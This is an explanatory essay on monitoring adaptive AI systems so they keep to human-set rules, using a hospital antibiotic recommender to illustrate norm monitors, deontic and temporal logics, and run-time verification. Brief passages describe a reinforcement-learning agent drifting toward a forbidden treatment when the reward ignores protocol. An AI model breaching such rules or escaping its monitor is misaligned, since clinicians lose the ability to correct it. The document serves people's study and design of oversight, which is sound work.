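# Monitoring adaptive AI systems so that learned agents keep to human-set rules in mixed human-AI teams

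## The task: a learning system, a team and the team's rules

An adaptive AI system is one whose response to the same input can change while it is in use. The change may come from retraining, from continued learning on new cases, or from memory and context that the system stores. In a mixed human-AI team, people and AI systems share a task and rely on one another to work in expected ways. Many of those expectations are rules, such as treatment protocols on a hospital ward or lending criteria in a bank. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with the rules while the system runs, and alerting someone when the two diverge. Research on monitoring draws on the study of multi-agent systems, in which several self-directed programs interact under shared norms, and on run-time verification, in which engineers check a program's execution against formal requirements.

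### A treatment recommender in a new hospital

*Monitoring AI systems* (Annet Onnes, 2022) uses the example of a system that recommends treatments from patient data to introduce the problem. Its developers train it on data from several hospitals so that it performs as well as possible on the general task. A particular hospital with its own protocols then starts using it. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, add that facts about the individual patient may also call for a different decision from the one the system suggests. Developers can write general constraints into the system's requirements, but not constraints that become clear only once the system is in use in a particular place.

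Antibiotic prescribing shows that the worry is practical. National guidelines draw on local laboratory data about which bacteria resist which drugs, so the right treatment for the same infection can differ between countries. *GP or ChatGPT?*, a comparison from March 2025, gave 24 short case descriptions to six language models and to one general practitioner each from Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway, and checked the answers against the national guidelines. The models scored between 92 and 100 per cent on diagnosis. The general practitioners referred to the correct guideline every time, but for the Norwegian guidelines the models did so in only 0 to 13 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, and a newer one with a search tool may well find the Norwegian document. Still, a model cannot work out a local rule from general medical skill alone, and the rule may be missing from its training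 data or have changed recently.

Suppose the hospital in Onnes's example reserves one broad-spectrum antibiotic (a drug that acts against many kinds of bacteria) for patients in whom a first drug has failed. The recommender learned from hospitals without that restriction. It recommends the reserved drug for a patient who has had no treatment yet.

### The parts of the framework

In Onnes's framework, the *target system* is the real process that the AI system models, such as the weather, a bank's loan decisions or, on the ward, the course of illness and treatment. Nobody has full access to it. The *AI system* contains a statistical model of that process, fitted to the observable part of the data, and turns an input (this patient's record) into an output (the reserved antibiotic). The people on the team have *expectations* about such outputs and use them to draw up *prescriptions*, which are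 instructions specific enough for a machine to check, in forms that range from logical formulas to probabilities. The *monitor* compares each input and output with the prescriptions and raises a *flag* when an output does not fulfil them. In the example, it raises a flag because the record shows no earlier drug that failed.

Onnes also divides the arrangement into four processes. People engineer a readable model of the prescriptions, and a training procedure fits a statistical model to data. In daily use, the AI system applies the statistical model to each case, and the monitor then applies the readable model to the case and the system's answer. Because the two models stay separate, the hospital can amend its protocol in the readable model without retraining anything, and the monitor can work without access to the AI system's internals.

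The team wants the recommender to show what Onnes calls intended behaviour, meaning output that is accurate and also adheres to the prescriptions. The monitor covers only adherence, and Onnes and colleagues say explicitly that their rule model is not there to measure performance. If the recommender proposes the permitted first drug for a patient who has a viral infection, and the protocol has no rule about this, the monitor raises no flag. The absence of flags is therefore not evidence of good medicine.

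### Norms, and who decides what is right

The prescriptions in this field usually come from norms. A norm here states what someone ought to do, may do or must not do, rather than what most people do. Onnes, following the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors, describes a norm as a principle about what to do together with a social fact about whom it applies to and when. The antibiotic rule has both parts, since it restricts a drug and it binds prescribers in this hospital for patients at a certain stage of treatment. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), sort norms by where their authority comes from. A legislature issues legal norms and an executive body enforces them. Social norms often emerge from interaction within a group, whose members then enforce them. Moral norms need no outside authority,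 and rational norms include the axioms of logic. A hospital protocol resembles a legal norm because an identifiable body writes it down and can change it, which makes it a far easier starting point for a machine than a ward's unwritten customs.

Onnes argues that people must decide which outputs are wrong. They set the expectations outside the monitor, and monitoring itself is "a technical operation devoid of assigning value". Her example is a bank that wants its automated loan decisions to stay fair. It is unclear what fairness would require of the bank, and the training data may not contain the answer, so someone has to supply one before monitoring can begin. In the short conference version, *Monitoring AI Systems*, Onnes (2022) cautions that even then, norms capture only part of the intended behaviour and do not dictate what is good. If the hospital's antibiotic rule is bad medicine, the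 monitor will keep flagging good recommendations until people change the rule.

This is true of a monitor once it is running, but less true of building one. Whoever sets up the monitor must choose which rules to include, what counts as a drug having "failed", and how strong the evidence of a breach must be before the monitor raises a flag. Onnes and colleagues concede that, for the measure they propose, the point at which a mismatch justifies a flag may depend on the field of application. In a hospital, where a missed breach and a needless interruption can both harm patients, choosing that point is a value judgement, and the people who answer for the protocol should make it.

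### Unusual is not the same as forbidden

A monitor for norms needs a prescriptive model, which captures what ought to happen, so anomaly detection is not enough. Anomaly detection relies on a descriptive model of what usually happens. To spot credit-card fraud, for example, a bank models normal transactions by their type, amount, place, time and frequency, then picks out those that do not fit. In a hospital, this method could flag a permitted treatment, because a patient with a rare disease may need a drug that the hospital gives only twice a year. It could also miss a breach of protocol. If half the doctors on the night shift skip the first-line antibiotic, a detector trained on the ward's records will treat the omission as normal. The two models sometimes agree, because a rule that everyone follows also becomes a statistical regularity, but a monitor cannot rely on that.

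Onnes points out that a case's probability, the obvious measure of its strangeness, is misleading when there are many possible cases, because each one then has a small probability. For example, a full patient record with forty entries is almost certainly unique, so the hospital cannot use its low probability to judge whether the treatment was allowed.

Onnes argues that the hospital could not use a second model, trained on examples of good behaviour, as the standard, because it would be one more model of the target system, much like the one already inside the recommender. Comparing the two would show where two statistical summaries of medical practice differ, but not which of them, if either, matches the protocol. The records are also a poor guide to the rules, because clinicians often fail to follow them. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language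 model* attributes this to complex cases, variable symptoms and the pressure of hospital work. A model trained on such records would learn these lapses too.

To train the second model only on compliant cases, the hospital would need the protocol to select them. The protocol would then already be the standard, and the model would be a less exact copy of it. The model would also be useless just after a rule changes, when no compliant cases exist yet. Onnes therefore proposes a model that people build directly from the prescriptions. Data-trained models can still be used to describe what the recommender actually does.

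### Checking before and checking during use

Much of the checking of medical AI takes place before deployment. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, for example, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) retrospectively compared a model's antibiotic recommendations with clinicians' prescribing. They argue that hospitals need structured offline tests like this, against auditable limits on antibiotic use, before they can consider clinical deployment. Such a test covers only the cases in its sample, whereas formal verification tries to establish that a system satisfies a requirement on every possible input. This requires either running through all the inputs or analysing the system's internals mathematically. Running through every possible patient record is infeasible, and Onnes assumes that the monitoring side lacks the access needed to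 analyse the internals.

A run-time monitor avoids the difficulty by checking only the cases that come up, rather than every possible patient. But it can flag a recommendation only after the system has made it, and a week without flags does not guarantee that the system will follow the rules for the next patient. A hospital therefore needs both monitoring and testing before deployment.

### When outputs feed back into training

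A recommender that learns during use needs monitoring, however thoroughly it was tested before installation. One could argue that thorough testing makes monitoring optional if the system never changes after it is installed. Onnes counts a system as learning if the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Her four-process diagram represents this with one extra arrow, from the outputs of daily use back to the training procedure.

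Without the arrow, training happens rarely, perhaps only once, and daily use takes the trained model as a fixed input. With it, training has to run often enough for the system to learn from its recent work, so training and use begin to run at similar frequencies and the model is no longer fixed. Any guarantee that relied on a fixed model is then no longer justified. In a hypothetical case, the hospital tests the recommender in January and finds no breach of the antibiotic rule. Over the winter, tired doctors accept some recommendations that stretch the rule, and the accepted cases go into the training data. By March the recommender proposes the reserved drug for a patient whose record matches one from the January test. The January result was correct, but it described a model that the hospital no longer uses. The monitor can still flag the March recommendation because it checks against the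 protocol, which has not changed.

Hospitals have reasons to want such a loop despite the risk. One weakness of language models in health care, according to *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship*, is that they often lack a way to take direct input from the clinicians who use them every day.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many methods for keeping learned behaviour within rules assume reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and feedback. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. It follows a *policy*, which is a mapping from states to actions, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many algorithms do this by estimating *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its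 policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent with good estimates can simply choose the action with the highest Q-value, even when the payoff is many steps away.

According to *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, treatment fits this scheme well because it involves a sequence of decisions whose results become known only later. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a system by Raghu and colleagues for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The state consisted of demographic data, laboratory values, vital signs, and fluid intake and output. Each action combined one of five dose ranges of intravenous fluid with one of five for a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions. The reward came at the end of the patient's stay and was positive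 if the patient survived.

That reward doesn't include a hospital's protocol, so the rules have to come from somewhere else. If two treatments lead to the same survival, the reward doesn't favor the one the rules allow, and if the forbidden one does slightly better in the data, the agent will learn to recommend it.

### Preventing a breach or responding to it

A team can hold its members to a norm by making violations impossible (*regimentation*), or by leaving them possible but watching for them and responding (*enforcement*). *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits this distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot and illustrates it with a bank. The bank can program its software so that an account never goes into the red, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. It can only have a rule against doing so. The paper remarks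 that a constraint nobody can break looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

On the ward, regimentation might mean ordering software that will not accept the reserved antibiotic unless the record shows an earlier drug. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in the Journal of Applied Logics, distinguish several ways to regiment a norm. Designers can build the norm into the agent's own decision-making, or they can leave the agent alone and have the surrounding system ignore the forbidden action or undo its effects. Each method greatly reduces the agent's autonomy. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, also note that regimentation makes systems rigid. Rigidity matters in medicine because a patient whose case the protocol did not anticipate may need the drug that the software blocks.

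Enforcement preserves that option but requires more mechanisms. Yan and colleagues divide it into monitoring behaviour, deliberating about it and applying sanctions. It works only for violations that someone can observe, just as a speeding fine depends on measuring the car's speed. Onnes's monitor covers only the monitoring step and does nothing further after flagging a violation. It is not obvious how to sanction a treatment recommender. A fine would have no effect on it, so the realistic responses are to overrule the recommendation, retrain the system or take it out of service.

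### The Utrecht project

Onnes's framework came out of a Dutch research project on this whole task, Utrecht University's *Monitoring and constraining adaptive systems*, which ran from 1 September 2020 to 1 September 2025. The project was part of a larger programme on hybrid intelligence, which Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* defines as the combination of human and machine intelligence to expand human intellect, not replace it. Utrecht University's advertisement for a doctoral candidate described raising adaptive agents "who need to learn to abide by our rules".

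The plan had two components. A *normative* component would model the constraints on the adaptive system in an intuitive form, so that people could inspect them and change them when a law or safety regulation changed. A *learning* component would model and predict the system's actual behaviour with respect to those constraints. For both, the researchers considered Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities, and the related sum-product networks, because people can build either kind by hand or learn it from data. For the learning component, they also considered deep generative models, which can recognise inputs unlike anything in their training data and generate new samples for forecasting the adaptive system's behaviour. Metrics comparing actual with desired behaviour would then determine whether to issue a warning.

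The hope was to warn people well before a violation occurred, which would have answered the main complaint against run-time monitoring, that it comes too late. The advertisement also described a monitor that "ultimately gets the adaptive system back on track". The project description, however, says that a person or the monitor could feed corrections into the system's learning algorithm, but that automated steering would probably be beyond the project's scope, which left correction mainly to people.

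The published work is narrower than the plan. Renooij's *Publications* lists four full conference papers with Onnes between 2023 and 2026. Two develop a way to detect conflicts between a system's output and a Bayesian network of acceptable behaviour, and the other two cover how to construct such networks and fill in their probabilities. All four concern the normative component, and none is about forecasting an adaptive system's behaviour. By the end of the project, its description on Onnes's staff page, Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*, referred to monitoring "AI systems" instead of the original "adaptive systems" and no longer mentioned prediction. The hospital example also remained an illustration. Onnes and colleagues explain that a proper evaluation in practice would first require a researched and tested model of the norms, and that producing one was far beyond the scope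 of their paper.

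## Writing the rules so that a machine can check them

Doctors and pharmacists write hospital protocols for colleagues who know what the words mean and when common sense calls for an exception, but a monitor can use only what someone has written down. Before it can check a recommendation against a protocol, people must break each sentence into a condition, a requirement and its exceptions, and define the terms that a nurse already understands.

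### The parts of a rule

Most rules are conditional. A guest at a formal event ought to wear a suit, but has no such duty at home. Logicians write such an *obligation* as O(p | q), "p is obligatory when q". A *prohibition*, F(p | q), is an obligation not to do p. In this field, a *permission*, P(p | q), usually means that someone has explicitly allowed p when q, not just that no rule forbids it. Such a permission overrides a general ban. For example, the hospital forbids the reserved antibiotic but permits it once a first drug has failed.

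A doctor who uses that permission has not broken the rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls a norm *defeated* when an exception to it holds. A *violation* occurs when the norm applies, no exception holds and the agent disregards it. A monitor should flag only violations.

Two obligations can also conflict. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a case known as Plato's dilemma, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but then their child needs to go to hospital. The person can't do both, so the rule base needs a *priority* that puts the child first.

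A *contrary-to-duty obligation* takes effect when someone breaks another obligation. In the standard example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is still a breach, though a smaller one than a red fence. Cottages by the sea are an exception and may have a fence of any colour. On the ward, the protocol might require doctors to tell the pharmacist if they have given the reserved drug without grounds. If the rule writer recorded this duty as an exception, doctors could give the drug without grounds as long as they reported it.

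Obligations with deadlines come in two forms. Airline passengers have a *maintenance* obligation to keep their phones in flight mode until the plane lands, and a single lapse before then breaks it. A library user has an *achievement* obligation to return a book before the due date, and doing so once is enough.

All of these norms regulate behaviour. A rule base also needs constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, because protocols use more abstract terms than patient records do.

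The oldest formal system for such reasoning, Standard Deontic Logic, fails on several of these cases. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so in this logic a duty to have a white fence entails a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the original ban. Worse, two conflicting obligations make everything obligatory. Logicians have proposed many replacements, but according to Hatschka and colleagues most of them lack efficient provers, with defeasible deontic logic the exception.

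### A red light in defeasible deontic logic

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduces this logic with a traffic rule. A driver must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. People see at once that the second part is an exception to the first. For an automated car, the rules must also state that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise there is nothing to make an exception to, and they must specify what counts as unsafe, for instance moving within one metre of another object.

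The logic has three kinds of rule. In a *strict* rule (→) the conclusion always follows. In a *defeasible* rule (⇒) it follows unless there is evidence to the contrary. A *defeater* (⇝) cannot establish anything itself and only stops a defeasible rule from reaching its conclusion, which makes it a natural way to write a permission. One way to write the traffic example is:

| Rule | Kind | Reading |
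|---|---|---|
| turn_right → proceed | strict, constitutive | Turning right counts as proceeding |
| ¬proceed → ¬turn_right | strict, constitutive | A car that does not proceed does not turn right |
| within_1m → ¬safe | strict, constitutive | Moving within one metre of an object counts as unsafe |
| ⇒ safe | defeasible, constitutive | Assume that it is safe |
| red ⇒ ¬proceed | defeasible, regulative | At a red light, do not proceed |
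| red, safe ⇝ turn_right | defeater, regulative | At a red light, turning right is permitted when safe |

Two of these lines go beyond Neufeld's wording. A prover applies rules only from left to right, so it needs the reversed form of "turning right counts as proceeding" to extend a ban on proceeding to right turns. It also needs a way to establish that a turn is safe. The rules in the table treat a turn as safe unless a sensor reports a problem. A more cautious writer would require positive evidence of safety.

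Suppose the light is red and a right turn would take the car within 60 centimetres of a cyclist. The facts are *red* and *within_1m*. The one-metre rule is strict, so the prover derives that the turn is unsafe and discards the assumption that it is safe. The defeater applies only if the turn is safe, so it has no effect. The red-light rule then obliges the car not to proceed, and the reversed counts-as rule turns this into an obligation not to turn right.

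When the cyclist rides off, the fact *within_1m* no longer holds. The assumption of safety then stands, and the defeater blocks the step from "do not proceed" to "do not turn right". The prover can no longer derive a ban on the turn, but the ban on proceeding still holds, so the car may not drive straight on.

SPINdle, the theorem prover that Neufeld uses, also marks how firmly each conclusion follows. In the cyclist case, "not safe" is *definite* because it follows from only a fact and a strict rule. "Do not turn right" is *defeasible* because a further exception could overturn it.

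The hospital's rule has the same structure. A defeasible rule forbids the reserved drug, a defeater applies when a first drug has failed, and a constitutive norm defines failure, perhaps as no improvement after 48 hours of treatment. The defeater does not apply to the untreated patient, so the prohibition stands.

When two defeasible rules contradict each other and nobody has ranked them, the prover derives neither conclusion. For example, a car should stay off the pavement but may have to mount it to let a fire engine pass. The rule writer settles the conflict by declaring one rule superior to the other.

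People do not always want a strict ranking of rules. Hatschka and colleagues encode norms in answer set programming, in which a solver looks for the set of conclusions with the least serious constraint violations. They give each obligation a level, and a breach at a higher level outweighs any number of breaches below it. Obligations at the same level have weights, so three minor duties together can balance one major duty. Choosing the levels and weights is a value judgement, as is choosing when a mismatch justifies a flag.

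### Describing violations in temporal logic

Engineers who verify software more often use linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a *run*, a sequence of states over time. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), it has operators for "always" (□), "at some point" (♢) and "until" (U). In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use a version for finite runs. They give each obligation a *violation specification*, a formula that becomes true when an agent breaks the obligation. In the table, β triggers the obligation, α is what it requires, and δ is the deadline.

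| Obligation | Violation specification | Example from a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Due at once | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) | A patient has a penicillin allergy (β), so the prescription must be penicillin-free (α) |
| Maintained until a deadline | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After admission with a suspected infection (β), the patient stays in isolation (α) until a negative test (δ) |
| Achieved before a deadline | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After the first dose (β), a doctor reviews the treatment (α) before the 48-hour mark (δ) |

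The isolation formula becomes true if the patient is out of isolation at some point after admission and no negative test has come back before then. The review formula becomes true if the 48-hour mark arrives and no doctor has reviewed the treatment. If the patient goes home after one day, the run ends before that mark and the formula stays false. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that is the right result.

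Permissions get a similar formula, which describes the circumstances that exempt an agent from a particular obligation.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, explains why translating a duty directly into logic fails, which is a reason to describe the breach instead. The obvious translation of "A is forbidden" is □¬A, "A never happens". But a norm can still apply after someone breaks it, whereas □¬A becomes false once A happens. Suppose a breach of the ban creates a duty to do B. The direct translation is "if A never happens, and A happens, then B". This condition contradicts itself, so the duty to do B never arises. Direct translation also fails for permission. Logicians usually define "permitted" as "not obligatory not to", so if "obligatory" becomes "always", "A is permitted" becomes "A will happen at some point".

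Governatori tests the idea on a fictional privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but a collector can make up for the breach by destroying the information before accessing it. The act also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. In the example, a company collects both kinds without an order, then destroys the personal information before accessing it. This makes up for the first breach, but the company never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Under Governatori's LTL version of the act, however, the company counts as compliant.

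Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, and that LTL can correctly classify every run as fully compliant, weakly compliant or violating. If C stands for the court order, A for collecting personal information, D for collecting medical information and B for destroying the personal data, the violating runs satisfy ♢(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬♢B))), where ∨ means "or". A run satisfies this formula if at some point there is no order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The company's run does, so it is classified as violating.

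Alechina and colleagues are right about what LTL can express, but they had to work out themselves that the medical ban ultimately depends on the court order, and they wrote the order into all three formulas. If the legislature adds a second ground for collecting personal information, such as consent, someone has to revise each formula. In a logic that represents permissions directly, that person could add one permission and the prover would derive the consequences. In a 2022 paper, Neufeld makes the related complaint that translating a complex set of norms into LTL by hand invites human error.

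Joining all the rules into one large formula that the agent must satisfy doesn't work either. In the inland cottage example, "there is never a fence, and any fence is always white" is logically equivalent to "there is never a fence", because a cottage without a fence automatically satisfies the colour rule. Once a fence is up, the formula is false whatever the fence's colour, so an agent guided by it has no reason to choose white paint. In the example of the dinner and the sick child, no run satisfies both duties, so a formula that joins them is false both for someone who takes the child to hospital and for someone who abandons both the child and the friend.

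*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) had already criticised an earlier method for allowing only one formula. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keep a separate violation specification for each norm, so that a red fence breaks two rules and a white fence only one. An agent can then learn from separate penalties, as in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024).

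### Choosing between the two

Defeasible deontic logic handles definitions, exceptions and priorities better than temporal logic does, but it handles time less well. Neufeld's 2022 method builds a new set of facts from each state, so another component must count the 48 hours and supply "review overdue" as a fact. The violation specifications handle the deadline themselves, but they cover only norms that regulate behaviour, so the definition of a failed drug has to go into the *labelling function*, which maps raw data to the facts that the rules mention.

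Both methods depend on that function. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that having one is a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could supply it. On a hospital ward, the function would have to determine from the notes whether the first drug failed. If it gets this wrong, the verdict will be wrong even if the proof is correct.

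The two kinds of logic also differ in how much computation they need. A prover for defeasible deontic logic takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base, but it has to run again for each new situation. A temporal formula becomes an *automaton*, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. A monitor needs little computation to use these automata, because it only has to store the current state of each one. A learning agent can need a lot, because its own states combine with those of every automaton. Ten norms with three automaton states each could multiply the number of situations it must learn about by 59,049.

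A pharmacist could check the table of traffic rules after a short explanation, since each line matches a sentence. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call defeasible deontic logics natural frameworks for reasoning about norms transparently, but they consider integrating them efficiently into learning agents an open problem. Few clinicians could check the temporal formulas, in which "¬δ U ¬α" and "¬α U δ" look alike but mean different things. A hospital might therefore write its drug restrictions in deontic logic and its deadlines as temporal formulas, with a plain-language version of each formula for the staff who approve it.

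### From principles to rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for deciding which rules to write. It illustrates the procedure with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

The team begins by listing what the robot can sense and do. Then ethicists, lawyers, users and others turn general principles into rules, using a measurable stand-in for each principle, such as whether the user assents to a call for help as the stand-in for autonomy. They write the rules in a restricted language that technical and non-technical people helped to design, built from the words "when", "then", "within" and "unless". One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within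 four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

The third stage checks the rules themselves for faults, and these two rules have a serious one. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards, the rules require the robot to call for help and also forbid it to. A model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences of events, finds this conflict. A second tool examines the rule set as a whole and finds that the robot can never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person cannot assent.

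Calinescu and colleagues fix the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, and the other fault by applying the ban only to people who are responsive. The robot must therefore also be able to ask whether the person is okay and recognise an answer. After one minute, none of the revised rules stops the robot from calling for help against the wishes of a fully alert person, a drawback they do not discuss. Giving the smoke alarm priority over the ban would have removed the conflict without weakening the protection of autonomy.

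In the remaining stages, engineers build the rules into the robot's training and controls, then verify a model of its design. In the example, verification shows that the robot would finish fetching ingredients before responding to a fall, and so would call for help too late. If the team cannot complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones, it cancels the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

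### Learning rules from examples

This procedure takes many people a lot of time, so researchers have also tried to extract norms from data. Alcaraz reviews about fifteen years of such work. One tool, Norms Miner, looks for norms in software developers' bug reports. About a quarter of what it reported was wrong, and it missed about a quarter of what it should have found (precision 0.73, recall 0.74). Methods based on observed behaviour also have no violations from which to infer a prohibition if everyone obeys it.

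Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA, looks for exceptions. It uses *formal argumentation*, which represents a dispute as a graph of arguments that attack one another. To find a cautious set of acceptable arguments, called the *grounded extension*, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats this with the rest. Suppose "a first drug failed" attacks "do not give the reserved drug", and "the patient never took the first drug" attacks "a first drug failed". Nothing attacks the argument that the patient never took the first drug, so the program accepts it and rejects the claim of failure. The prohibition then applies again.

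ARIA starts from a table of past situations, each marked with whether someone took a particular action. Every feature of a situation, such as "safety = high", is a possible argument. The algorithm begins with a single argument for the action and adds attacks one by one, searching for the graph that predicts the recorded decisions with the fewest errors. If several graphs are equally accurate, it prefers the one with the fewest attacks. For a new case, it keeps only the arguments that match the facts and checks whether the action is in the grounded extension.

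On six standard datasets, ARIA's accuracy averaged 91.5 per cent. It was more accurate than a common statistical classifier on heart disease (79.3 against 57.8 per cent) and less accurate on wine types (91.7 against 99.1 per cent). Alcaraz also tried it on 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The resulting graph agreed with the human choice in 98.4 per cent of test cases. In one example, its reasons for sparing two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally were the legality of the crossing and the equal number of children in each group.

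The graph is readable, an advantage over most learned models. But it captures what respondents chose, and they had no authority to set rules for cars. Prescribing records also include lapses, so a hospital could use ARIA only to draft a list of exceptions its doctors seem to make. The protocol committee would then decide which exceptions to allow.

### When the rule-makers disagree

The committee, the recommender's manufacturer, the regulator and the patients may all want different rules. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component designed to find agreement among such stakeholders. Stakeholders cannot be consulted on every decision, so each supplies a set of norms in advance, and the component builds arguments from these norms and the facts of the case.

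An earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), contains a useful test case. A smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. Under the parents' norms, the house should alert them but not the police. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law requires the house to alert the police. The teenager argues that the legal ban does not cover medical use.

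Jiminy takes three steps, and goes on to the next only if the dilemma remains:

1. It examines how the stakeholders' arguments bear on one another. An observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the teenager's argument, but the parents, the manufacturer and the law still disagree.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms and reasons from all of them together. The manufacturer's privacy rule has an exception for legal duties, and the law's norms establish such a duty, so on a natural reading the manufacturer's objection disappears. The parents' objection remains.
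3. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this kind of situation. Such a rule might favour the law for serious crimes and the parents for minor ones.

Majority voting would have favoured the parents and the manufacturer, whatever their reasons. Jiminy relies on the content of the norms where it can, and ranks the parties behind them only when that content doesn't settle the matter. It can also explain a recommendation by listing the arguments that survived and the ones they defeated.

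The last step is the most contentious, since whoever writes the precedence rules decides the hardest cases. The 2018 version ranked values instead of stakeholders, with legality first and health last, but the difficulty remained. Whether the house had a clear answer depended on the method used to compare sets of values. One method favoured calling the police, while another produced a tie because both sides had appealed to health.

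### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this work is that no rule base can cover every case. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient. Liao and colleagues accept that Jiminy can handle only the kinds of situation that its stakeholders predicted. They answer that the law has the same limitation, because legislators do not foresee every danger either. Legal practitioners interpret what legislators wrote, and legislators amend it when a new threat appears. People can amend a rule base offline in the same way.

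The comparison with law is only partly reassuring, because a judge can interpret a statute in the case at hand, whereas an offline amendment comes too late for the patient who revealed the gap. Software cannot yet do the judge's job. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2025 seminar, includes a statement by Timotheus Kampik of the software company SAP that it is still up to humans to handle exceptions intelligently and to violate norms deliberately for the sake of values. According to the report, deviating from the formal rules may be justified if their writer left out a possibility that the informal policy allowed.

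The harm a gap in the rules does depends on the kind of gap and on what the system does with the monitor's verdict. If the writer forgot an exception, the general prohibition applies and the monitor flags a treatment it should have allowed. A doctor can overrule that flag in a minute, but a block on the order is harder to get past. If the writer forgot a danger, the monitor raises no flag and nothing prompts anyone to look. Adding exceptions will not fix this second kind of gap, which someone has to find by reviewing unflagged cases.

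## Checking behaviour against explicit rules while the system runs

A hospital that has written its protocol as formulas still has to connect them to what happens on the ward. *Monitoring norms*, a survey of the field by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, lists three stages of this work. Engineers generate a monitor from the rule, set up the running system to send it the relevant events, and have the monitor analyse them as they arrive.

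### From events to a verdict

The monitor receives a record of each event, such as a new entry on a drug chart. The labelling function turns this record into facts. Each rule has its own automaton, and the facts determine which state the automaton moves to. Every state has a verdict of *violated*, *satisfied* or *not yet known*.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three verdicts for a rule. The rule is "violated" if no continuation of the events so far could satisfy it, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise. The method builds one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. The verdict is "violated" once the rule's automaton can't accept any continuation, and "satisfied" once the negation's automaton can't. The method then merges the two into one machine with as few states as possible, which gives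 each verdict at the earliest event that justifies it. In the worst case, the size of this machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule's formula, but many useful rules need only three states.

Suppose the hospital requires the recommender to inform a nurse after raising an alert about a patient and before the patient's next dose. This obligation has a trigger (the alert), a required act (informing a nurse) and a deadline (the dose). Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give a short procedure for checking such obligations. It needs to store only the current facts and whether a duty is outstanding. At each step, it first checks for the trigger, which creates a duty. If a duty is outstanding and the deadline arrives without the required act, the rule is violated. If the act takes place, the duty ends.

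As an automaton, the procedure has three states: *clear*, *pending* and *violated*. Here it follows one patient through a day:

| Time | Event | Facts | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | A nurse gives a dose | dose | clear | not yet known |
| 09:10 | The recommender raises an alert about kidney function | alert | pending | not yet known |
| 09:25 | A technician takes blood | none | pending | not yet known |
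| 09:40 | A nurse acknowledges the recommender's message | informed | clear | not yet known |
| 12:00 | A nurse gives a dose | dose | clear | not yet known |
| 15:30 | The recommender raises a second alert | alert | pending | not yet known |
| 16:00 | A nurse gives a dose | dose | violated | violated |
| 16:05 | A nurse acknowledges the message | informed | violated | violated |

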